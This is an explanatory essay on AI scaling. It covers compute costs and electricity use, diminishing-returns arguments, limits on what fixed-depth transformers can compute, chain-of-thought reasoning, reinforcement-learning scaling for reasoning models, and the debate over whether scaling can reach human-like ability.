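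Money may become a tighter limit than electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's supply. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep growing at this rate for a while by taking a larger share of that supply, since together they had only 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. After that, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year. Three doublings would bring spending to 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that the pace can't last unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. But a slowdown would not halt progress, because even constant spending adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

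AI data centers had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that under governments' stated policies, data centers of all kinds would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). Our World in Data describes an IEA scenario in which data centers use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, about half of it for AI. Half of 1,000 terawatt-hours a year is an average of 57 gigawatts. Ostrovsky's extrapolation of current trends gives 100 gigawatts of demand in the United States alone. The estimates differ partly because the IEA allows for delays in grid connections and shortages of equipment,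 while Ostrovsky assumes that builders will overcome them.

So far the strain is mostly local. The gas turbines that xAI installed for its first Colossus data center, in Memphis, raised nitrogen dioxide levels nearby. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year earlier, and Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor who attributes up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Some observers instead blame the grid operator's flawed forecasts.

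### Training a model and using it

The world's data centers use about 500 terawatt-hours a year, so they consume as much electricity in nine hours as the example run does in 100 days. Total consumption depends much more on how many chips run all year, for research and for answering users, than on any single training run.

The energy of one answer can be calculated the same way, but using a model takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 6. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those count. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, a 500-token answer takes 10¹⁴ FLOPs, in line with Ostrovsky's figure of about 100 trillion calculations per response. That is a quarter of a second of work for the chips in the example and uses about 0.1 watt-hours.

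Published estimates are higher. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, finds that estimates converge around 0.3 watt-hours for a typical text query. Ostrovsky gives 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Chips also run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train models, because they spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory for each new token.

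The training run's 490 gigawatt-hours would power 1.6 trillion queries at 0.3 watt-hours each. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. If each sent ten queries a day, they would use that much electricity in a little over five months.

Longer reasoning raises these figures sharply. The link blog skybrian quotes 2026 IEA estimates, which count only the chips' energy use, of about 1.1 watt-hours for a standard request to an AI agent and about 50 for one with reasoning. By Ostrovsky's calculation, an average American household would have to send over 400 chatbot messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%. Six agent requests with reasoning a day would have the same effect. Total consumption can therefore rise even as each kind of query uses less energy, if people send more queries and choose more demanding ones.

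### The fourth-power argument

Thompson and colleagues argued in 2020 that neural networks need so much computation because of the flexibility that makes them useful. Random error shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so dividing a model's typical error by k takes at least k² times as many examples. Deep learning also tends to work best with more parameters than examples. The image classifier Noisy Student, for instance, had 480 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labeled images. The number of parameters must therefore grow at least as fast as the number of examples. Training computation is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows by a factor of at least k² × k², or k⁴. Halving the error takes at least 16 times the computation, and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 10,000 times.

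A simulation in the same paper shows how much more data a flexible model can need. Only ten of 1,000 possible factors affected the answer. A model with just those ten needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy. A model with all 1,000 needed 1,500 observations, or 175 with a training method that pushes most weights to zero. The flexible model is still the better choice when nobody knows the right ten factors, because a model that lacks one of them eventually stops improving, however much data it gets.

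Thompson and colleagues call the fourth power a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it fits language models only loosely. Language models have far fewer parameters than training tokens, but the Chinchilla results indicate that both should increase at the same rate, so computation still grows as the square of the data. The 1/√n rule is more doubtful, because it depends on how one measures error. The 2022 revision extends the rule to cross-entropy loss, but the excess loss from estimating probabilities by counting shrinks as 1/n, so computation would grow only as the square of performance. Real language models need more computation than either power implies. The Chinchilla formula requires roughly a hundred times as much computation to halve the reducible loss, which corresponds to a power of about 6.5.

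### What the survey found and forecast

To see how computation had grown in practice, Thompson and colleagues reviewed 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation, and recognizing names in text. Few of the papers reported the amount of computation used. For ImageNet, a standard test in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories, the team plotted the error rates of 51 models against the computation for one pass through each network. Computation grew as the ninth power of performance, with a margin of error that put the exponent between 7 and 13.9. Halving the error therefore took about 500 times as much computation.

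For the other tasks, the team had to estimate computation from the number, speed and running time of the processors, with 13 to 33 models per task. The power was 7.7 for question answering and about 50 for the remaining three tasks. At a power of 50, halving the error takes about 10¹⁵ times the computation. The revision covered 1,527 papers and, for ImageNet, measured total training computation instead of the computation for a single pass. The ImageNet power rose to 12.5, which means that halving the error takes more than 5,000 times the computation.

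The 2020 paper extended these curves to lower error rates. The table gives some results from the more optimistic of the paper's two types of curve.

| Task | Lowest error in 2020 | Target | Computation (FLOPs) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 11.5% | 5% | 10²⁸ | $100 billion |
| Object detection | 46.7% | 30% | 10³² | $10¹⁵ |
| Question answering | 4.6% | 2% | 10²⁴ | $10 million |
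| Translation | 54.4% | 30% | 10³² | $10¹⁵ |

Thompson and colleagues did not mean these figures as budgets, because they expected researchers either to find much more efficient methods or to stop making progress. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues made the same case to a wider audience in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021). They wrote that if recent gains continued, the ImageNet error would reach 5% by 2025, and training such a system would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

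Data in the 2022 revision contradict the 2020 curve for object detection. Between the two versions, the lowest error fell from 46.7% to 36.7%. According to the curve, this should have taken roughly 80,000 times as much computation, or nearly 10²⁸ FLOPs, at a cost of some $80 billion. No training run had used nearly that much by 2022, and the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs is still far smaller. The newer data fit the ImageNet curve better, since the lowest error fell from 11.5% to 9%, which the curve says requires only about 30 times the computation.

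The highest powers are probably too high because the curves, like the 2020 scaling law for language models, allow error to fall to zero, which flattens the fitted line. Translation error, for example, is the shortfall from a perfect score for overlap with a reference translation, and Thompson and colleagues note that even a human translator might not reach a perfect score. Rough estimates of computation flatten the line further. Because the power is 1 divided by the slope of that line, a small change in a small slope changes the power a lot. A slope of 0.02 gives a power of 50, and 0.03 gives 33.

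In July 2020, a commenter on an AI safety forum raised a different objection, that the paper drew on scattered results from the literature and ignored the controlled experiments behind scaling laws. The revision acknowledges such experiments and defends the survey as a better way to capture innovation across the field. That aim is reasonable, but a survey mixes the effect of computation with the effects of newer designs, larger datasets and better tuning. Scaling laws from controlled experiments are the better guide to what the next, larger version of a known design will cost.

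The general warning was right about the dependence on computation but wrong about how soon costs would become prohibitive. Computation for leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Thompson and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-3 at over $4 million, and training Grok 4 five years later cost over a hundred times as much. In 2021, they cited as a sign of trouble a European supermarket chain that had dropped a useful sales-forecasting system because it cost too much to train and run. A system with one use has to earn back its whole cost from that use, while developers of language models can spread the cost over many. Customers have been willing to pay, and Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

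### Communication between processors

More money helps only if large numbers of chips can work together. Végh (2020), in *Which scaling rule applies to large Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that they can't, and that communication would limit networks to just above "toy" size. The argument starts from Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a job has to run in sequence and N processors share the rest, the job runs faster by a factor of

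1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With s = 1%, a thousand processors give a speedup of 91, and no number of processors can give more than 100.

Végh counts communication as part of s, arguing that two layers of m units exchange m² messages over a shared connection while the number of computing operations grows only with m, so wider layers spend a growing share of their time waiting. Végh cites experiments in which adding machines stopped helping after a few dozen, and a brain simulation that stalled at about 80,000 neurons on hardware meant for a billion.

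Developers have since trained single models on tens of thousands of chips. Amdahl's law still holds, but the sequential part of the work turned out to be tiny. Even if communication caused the whole gap between maximum and useful speed in the example run on 145,000 chips, the sequential fraction s would be only about 0.001%.

Végh's count of operations does not match how developers run these networks. Each chip computes a large block of a layer at once, as a matrix multiplication, rather than each unit having its own processor. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the chips perform about 200 million FLOPs per token and pass on only 10,000 numbers. Doubling the width quadruples the computation but only doubles the numbers to pass on, so wider layers need less communication relative to their computation, the opposite of what Végh predicted. Chips also process many tokens between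 exchanges, and they have fast dedicated links where Végh assumed a shared one. Communication still costs money and uses power. The switches that connect the chips are one reason Epoch AI doubles the chips' own power draw in its estimates.

### Better algorithms and cheaper answers

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. In their 2020 data on image classification, Thompson and colleagues found that three years of algorithmic improvement helped about as much as a tenfold increase in computing power. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a reduction of almost threefold a year. Combined with a 1.49-fold yearly increase in the computation chips deliver per dollar, this would cut the cost of matching an old result about fourfold a year.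 Training budgets still rise because developers use the savings to train larger and better models.

Better algorithms may themselves require more computing power to find or to use, a possibility Thompson and colleagues raised in 2020. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined whether using them requires more. Ho's team had estimated the total gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. When Gundlach's team tested the main innovations on small models, those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

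The team explained much of the gap with experiments at several scales, which showed that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation. Extrapolating to the size of leading models, the team could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The extrapolation is long, so the exact figure is uncertain. But if the pattern is right, someone training a small model today has gained far less than the headline figure from a decade of research, and developers who stopped scaling would also give up some of the benefit of future designs.

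The price of using a model has fallen even faster than the cost of training one to a given standard. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5 on the MMLU exam questions fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, about 280-fold. Improvements in chip performance per dollar account for only about a factor of two of that drop. The rest came from smaller models that match older large ones, more efficient ways of running them, and competition between suppliers.

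Such comparisons hold the model's ability constant, but many users switch to more capable models. A newer model that reasons at length can use a hundred times as many tokens on a task, which cancels a hundredfold fall in the price per token. The hourly price of renting an AI chip can also rise. Epoch AI reports that it went up by about 30% in the first months of 2026, most likely because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying computing capacity faster than the industry could add it.

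## What a fixed number of layers can compute, and what longer reasoning adds

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before an answer partly because a single pass through their layers allows only a limited number of sequential steps. But George Cybenko proved in 1989 that even a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function of inputs between 0 and 1 to any desired accuracy, if the layer is wide enough. Researchers call this property universal approximation.

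According to *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), the number of units a shallow network needs to approximate continuous functions in general grows exponentially with the number of inputs. As with tables of yes-or-no inputs, this is because each added input multiplies the number of cases the network has to cover. More layers can help a great deal when the function applies simple operations to the results of earlier operations, but not when it has no pattern. The theorem also doesn't establish whether gradient descent can find the right weights.

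### Folding an interval

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gives a simple example of what depth adds. On inputs between 0 and 1, a layer of two rectified units can compute

fold(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

For x up to ½, the second unit is inactive and the output is 2x. Above ½, the output is 2 − 2x. The output therefore rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so 0.3 and 0.7 both give 0.6. The layer in effect folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its original length. A second layer of the same kind folds the result again, and because the first layer's output covers the whole interval twice, the second layer's output has two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces, so ten layers, with 20 units in total, produce 1,024 pieces.

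A network with a single hidden layer can only add its units' outputs together, and each unit bends the line at one point. A line with 1,024 pieces has 1,023 bends, so the layer needs at least 1,023 units. For twenty folds, a single layer needs over a million units, while the deep network needs 40.

Telgarsky turned this into a classification problem, with 2ᵏ evenly spaced points labelled 0 and 1 in alternation. For k = 23 there are about 8.4 million points. A network of 46 layers, with at most two units in each, can label all of them correctly. Any network with two layers of up to 512 units each mislabels at least a sixth of them.

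Counting bends gives a general bound on the number of straight pieces. Suppose the signals entering a layer together have P straight pieces, separated by P − 1 bends. Each unit can add at most one bend per piece, where its weighted sum crosses zero, so W units add at most WP bends and the total is at most (W + 1)P pieces. A network with one input and K such layers therefore produces at most (W + 1)ᴷ pieces. Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On Expressivity of Height in Neural Networks*, prove this bound as a baseline for their own design, which links units within a layer. They also show that ordinary networks can reach the bound with three units per layer. With ten layers of two units, the formula gives 59,049 pieces, but the true maximum is no more than 16,807. The same twenty units in one layer produce at most 21.

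The number of pieces measures what a network could represent, which is a weak guide to what it will learn. After ten folds the function is so steep that moving the input by a thousandth can take the output from 0 to 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures the complexity of a network by the size of its weights instead of the number of its units. By that measure, the complexity of a network that computes this function grows exponentially with the number of folds, whatever the network's depth, and the advantage of depth disappears. The example also depends on exact scaling. If each layer folded the interval without stretching it back, computing the smaller of x and 1 − x, every layer after the first would leave the function unchanged.

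Theorists choose the functions in these proofs to be hard for shallow networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how they adjust the number of teeth in a sawtooth function until it is just beyond what a shallow network can compute. The proofs show that some functions need depth, but not that many useful tasks resemble those functions.

### The limit on one pass

Complexity theory gets closer to useful tasks by describing how a problem's difficulty grows with the length of its input. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if it must answer in a single pass. Limited precision here means that the bits used to store each number grow with the logarithm of the token count, so doubling the text adds only a fixed number of bits to each.

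TC⁰ consists of the problems that shallow circuits of threshold gates can solve. A threshold gate closely resembles Rosenblatt's unit and checks whether at least, or at most, k of its inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and the depth must stay the same for all lengths. In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, one simple procedure must also generate the circuits for all lengths.

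In outline, the proof replaces each part of the transformer with a constant-depth threshold circuit. Attention, for example, multiplies and adds numbers from all the tokens, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth. Each layer therefore becomes a fixed number of circuit levels, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers becomes a circuit of constant depth.

TC⁰ includes multiplication, sorting and parity, the problem that Minsky and Papert's restricted perceptrons could not solve. A version of the shell game probably lies outside it. Someone hides a ball under one of five cups and reads out a long list of swaps, and the task is to say where the ball ends up. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which most theorists believe is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. Constant-depth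 circuits can solve the four-cup version.

Merrill and Sabharwal list harder examples, such as deciding whether a set of facts and if-then rules, each with a single conclusion, leads to a contradiction. This problem is among the hardest in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. If a transformer could solve it in one pass at every length, all of P would lie inside TC⁰, which few theorists consider possible.

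Making the network bigger doesn't remove this limit. Wider layers add gates but no depth, and extra layers increase the depth but leave it fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that the limit comes from parallelism, which also makes transformers easy to scale. Thousands of chips can train a transformer together because most of its computation happens in parallel, and any equally parallel design would probably face a similar limit. They call this the parallelism tradeoff.

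The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it sounds, because it concerns exact answers on inputs of unlimited length. In the cups example, a network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes 20 rounds for a million swaps. A stack of 100 layers could therefore, in principle, track the ball through any list short enough for it to read. Repeated squaring is a more serious case. The task is to square a number, keep the remainder after division by a large number whose factors are secret, and repeat. Each step needs the result of the one before, and nobody knows a shortcut, so a fixed stack would run out of layers quickly.

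If numerical precision is limited to a constant number of bits, as it is on real chips, the class shrinks to AC⁰, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). AC⁰ circuits have no threshold gates and can't decide whether most of a long row of bits are 1. Real chips use enough bits that this makes little difference at ordinary sequence lengths. A trained model can also fail at problems well inside either class because training didn't find the solution.

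### Writing out the steps

These limits apply to a single pass, and a model that writes a chain of thought runs a new pass for every token. In the shell game, the model can write the ball's position after every swap. Each pass then only has to look up the last position and apply one swap, which takes very few layers. The number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text instead of being limited by the number of layers.

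The written token is essential because only it can carry a result back to the first layer. Attention also gives later tokens access to the vectors of earlier ones, but each layer can use only what the layers below it produced. A result that first appears at layer 60 can therefore reach layer 61 of a later token, but not layer 1.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* shows that a transformer of constant depth that writes T steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve. In the construction, the transformer writes the value of one gate per token, looking up the values of that gate's inputs in the text so far. In the paper's experiments, writing out the steps greatly raised accuracy on composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, especially for models with few layers.

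How much the chain helps depends on its length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the model stays within a class close to TC⁰. With a number of steps proportional to the input length, it can do everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the shell game. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) reports Merrill and Sabharwal's result that transformers with a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) gives the same equivalence and adds that a transformer with no limit on the length of its chain can simulate any computer program.

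Fan and Xiao (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, removed the reasoning chain from models that had learned to use it. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow computation can reach, and prove that replacing the chain with filler or a repeat of the question lowers accuracy to that ceiling. For the most serial tasks, the ceiling is chance. They also trained small transformers on problems like the shell game. Models trained with a chain solved every input length but fell to chance when the team erased it, while models trained without one dropped to the ceiling as the inputs got longer. Open-weight reasoning models, given the same problem in words, also fell to the baseline without their chains.

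This is strong evidence for these tasks, which Fan and Xiao chose because the limits on performance are known. It is much less clear how much of legal analysis or programming is equally serial. Still, the result does distinguish sampling many short answers from producing one long chain of reasoning. Fan and Xiao point out that running a model any fixed number of times is still a shallow computation. Voting among a hundred short answers may correct random errors, but it doesn't supply the sequence of steps that one long chain does.

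A chain of thought is also an inefficient way to compute. A transformer that simulated a billion steps of a program, at one token per step, would use about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs if it were the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A laptop runs a billion simple steps in about a second, so a model with access to a computer should write the program and run it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* includes the caveat that its positive results concern what transformers can express and don't guarantee that training will teach a model to use the steps well.

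### Why networks stopped getting deeper

Developers could also provide more serial steps by adding layers, but they have added few. GPT-3 had 96 layers in 2020. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026), an essay from the research company Q Labs, finds that leading models still have about 100. It estimates that reasoning at the time of use has meanwhile grown 10,000-fold.

One reason is speed, because the units in a layer can compute at the same time but the layers must run one after another. Research also gave developers little reason to go deeper. In the 2020 scaling experiments, the balance between width and depth barely affected the loss. In the same year, Yoav Levine and colleagues derived that the best depth for a transformer grows only as the logarithm of its width. Each doubling of the width therefore adds the same small number of layers to the best depth, and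 deepening a network without widening it gains little. But Yi Tay and colleagues found in 2021 that deeper, narrower models did better on practical tasks even at a similar pretraining loss.

In 2025, Wenfang Sun and colleagues gave a mechanism for the weak returns. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector. In the usual design, the layer rescales its input to a standard size but does not rescale the running vector, so the vector keeps growing and each addition changes it proportionally less. Suppose, as a simple model, that every layer adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction. After 100 layers the sum has a length of about 10, and the next layer changes it by about a tenth. Sun and colleagues called this shrinking effect of later layers the curse of depth. Researchers can observe it by applying the model's final output step to the running vector after every layer,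 a method called the logit lens. In many models the prediction settles well before the last layer.

Chen and colleagues, whose paper underlies the Q Labs essay, tested two remedies. The first rescales the running vector at a few points in the stack and adds back the output of the early layers. The second starts training with a shallower network and deepens it partway through by adding copies of a block of trained layers, which then train separately. The idea is that networks learn simple patterns first, so training at full depth from the start wastes computation. The table shows how many times as much computation a standard transformer needed to reach the same loss.

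| Design | At 10¹⁸ FLOPs | At 10²⁰ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| More layers only | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Rescaling only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| More layers and rescaling | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| More layers, rescaling and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Adding layers alone gave a small gain that didn't increase with scale, which is consistent with the earlier pessimism about depth. With the remedies, the advantage widened. By the logit-lens measure, the growing network used 36 layers at 10²⁰ FLOPs, about twice as many as the standard network.

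To check the trend, the team trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times as much computation as the largest run used to fit it. The model's loss was slightly below the forecast. It also matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of tests with about a twentieth of the computation, but the two models were trained on different data. A standard transformer trained on the same data needed only 1.8 times as much computation, so most of the twentyfold difference must come from better data and training methods.

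Vegesna and Dahal project a 3.1-fold saving in computation at 10²⁶ FLOPs. The fitted exponents are 0.1112 for the standard design and 0.1168 for the new one, which implies that the saving grows by about 12% with every tenfold increase in computation. The difference between the exponents is small, and the projection extrapolates it to 80,000 times the computation of the largest run. The projection also relies on a loss floor estimated from the standard transformer, and fitted floors have proved unreliable. A gain at the scale already tested is well supported, but the 3.1-fold figure is a guess that can only be checked with a much larger run.

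The essay's other experiments use deeper networks but provide weaker evidence. In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained networks of 4 to 1,024 layers to move simulated humanoids through a maze. With 4 layers the figure fell over or threw itself at the goal, with 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it folded itself over a wall. Q Labs reproduced the pattern up to 256 layers. Its language models, trained on one billion tokens, also kept improving up to 128 layers at a fixed width. These results show that very deep networks can work, but because adding layers at a fixed width also adds parameters and computation, they don't show that depth is the best use of those resources.

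Vegesna and Dahal also argue that the chain of thought is a poor substitute for depth. The final vector holds around 100,000 bits, while a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17. The loss is smaller than this comparison suggests, because the higher layers can still use the vectors from earlier tokens when they process later ones. People can also read the written steps to monitor the model. Vegesna and Dahal accept this advantage, and recommend scaling both depth and the chain of thought until researchers can put a network's internal reasoning into words.

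### Training models to use a longer chain

Long chains of thought help only if the model has learned to use them. Developers mainly scaled pretraining before they began to scale reinforcement learning (RL) that trains models to produce such chains. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dates this shift to 2024 in remarks quoted in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

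In a common training method, the model writes several attempts, say 16, at a problem with a checkable answer, and a program marks each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt's score is its mark minus the group's average. If four attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt scores 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

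The computation used for reinforcement learning (RL) started small and grew quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 100,000 chip-hours for RL, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining computation. OpenAI used over ten times as much RL computation for o3 as for o1.

Khatri and colleagues also looked for a scaling law. For a given model and set of problems, they found that the share of correct answers R follows an S-shaped curve:

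R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

C is the amount of computation used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling on the score. C_mid is the computation that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, which used 100,000 chip-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. The best recipe had a ceiling of 61% on unseen mathematics problems from the same collection as the training problems.

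Its steepness, B, was about 2. At that value, three times C_mid produces 90% of the possible gain and ten times produces 99%, so more of the same training soon adds little. Further progress requires a higher ceiling. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed training at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model, a mixture of experts, had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's results with a sixth of its RL computation. Because bigger networks and longer chains of reasoning increase what RL can achieve, it is misleading to treat the three as competing approaches.

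Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches a model new ways of reasoning or makes it choose its existing ones more reliably. One test is to compare Pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt, with Pass@1024, the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts. After RL, it solves six of them in 80% of attempts and never solves the other four. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 48%, while Pass@1024 falls from almost 100% to 60%.

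Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training most often raised Pass@1 and lowered Pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task that the larger model had rarely solved, its Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. In the larger model's solutions to 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question.

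Those strategies needn't be new, because one that the original model uses once in a hundred attempts can easily fail to appear in 16. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that shifting probability among existing strategies is enough to produce either result. Their runs lasted only 200 training steps, so they provide little evidence about what models can learn in the far longer runs at leading companies. The distinction between new and existing strategies may also matter less in practice than it seems, because a model that finds a proof once in a million attempts is of little use until training makes the proof likely.

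### The dispute over efficiency

The clearest public figures on the returns to RL training and longer reasoning come from OpenAI's charts. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), compared two curves that OpenAI published for o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition. Multiplying the inference computation by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying the RL computation by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need a 10,000-fold increase to take the score from 20% to 80%. A later chart gave this estimate some support, since a total increase of about 10,000-fold by the end of o3's training took the score from 26% to 88%. Comparing o1 with o3 at different lengths of reasoning, Ord found that using ten times the RL computation had about the same effect as using three times the tokens.

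The amount of feedback helps explain the difference. Pretraining gives the model feedback on its prediction at every token, whereas in RL a model may write 10,000 tokens and get feedback only on whether the answer was right. Ord estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

Scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) was inexpensive while it made up a small part of the total training cost. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the whole training bill by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord concluded in November 2025 that RL might bring another jump or two, after which inexpensive gains would end and progress would depend mostly on longer reasoning. Longer reasoning is a greater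 expense because its cost recurs with every question. When Ord compared an earlier Claude model with its reasoning successor, he found that most of the improvement came from chains of reasoning about 30 times as long.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning is often the more efficient way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve, but disputes how strongly the RL figures support Ord's conclusion. The figures come from slopes read from a few points on charts without numbered axes, and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was cheap. Better methods can also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe's curve was more than twice as steep as an older method's.

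That last comparison only partly answers Ord. A steeper curve reaches its ceiling sooner, so the compute needed to raise the ceiling matters more in the long run, and the published curves for leading models don't show how much that is. Ord also reads the straight lines in OpenAI's charts as the middle of an S-curve, and on that reading the 10,000-fold figure can't hold at every scale.

Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of longer reasoning falls over time. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.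 This is a good reply to the claim that the high cost is permanent, but it doesn't make the newest abilities cheap, and Ord's argument is mainly about those.

Neither side has the data to settle the matter because developers keep their RL curves secret, but the overall pace of progress is easier to observe. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. By this measure, progress had not slowed a year after Ord's forecast. But Ord had assumed that progress in pretraining had stalled, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. Better pretraining may therefore have hidden a slowdown in the returns to RL.

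## Whether scaling alone can reach human-like ability

People who argue that scaling is enough may be making any of three claims. The size claim is that a network trained to predict text will reach human-like ability if developers keep making it larger. The recipe claim is that the same kind of network will get there with reinforcement learning, long reasoning, and tools for running code or storing notes. The compute claim is that any method that reaches human-like ability will need vast computation.

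"Human-like" is also ambiguous. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that needed a million practice examples for every new job could meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's.

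### Who claims what

Hardly anyone still claims that larger networks alone will reach human-like ability. OpenAI's founders came closest to that view. Sam Altman, quoted by MacKenzie, recalls an almost "religious" level of belief that networks would keep improving with scale. GPT-4.5 came closest to a public test, because it was a larger model that answered without long reasoning. It improved on GPT-4o by less than half as much as o3 did. Pachocki holds a milder version of the claim, that pretraining is the source of a model's intelligence.

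Dario Amodei makes the most direct version of the recipe claim, that clever techniques matter much less than computation, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working at scale. He wrote this argument down in 2017 and stood by it in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He counts both text prediction and reinforcement learning as such objectives, so he sees reasoning models as a continuation of scaling. He gave about a 90% chance that what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center will exist within ten years.

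Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is less sure. He said in December 2025 that developers must scale current systems as far as possible, because scaling will be at least a key part of the final system and might be all of it. He guessed that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed.

The essay cited most often in favour of scaling, Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), supports only the claim about compute. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation work best in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually plan as if computing power were fixed, so they build human knowledge into their systems. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, this knowledge helped at first, but search and learning on faster machines later produced better results.

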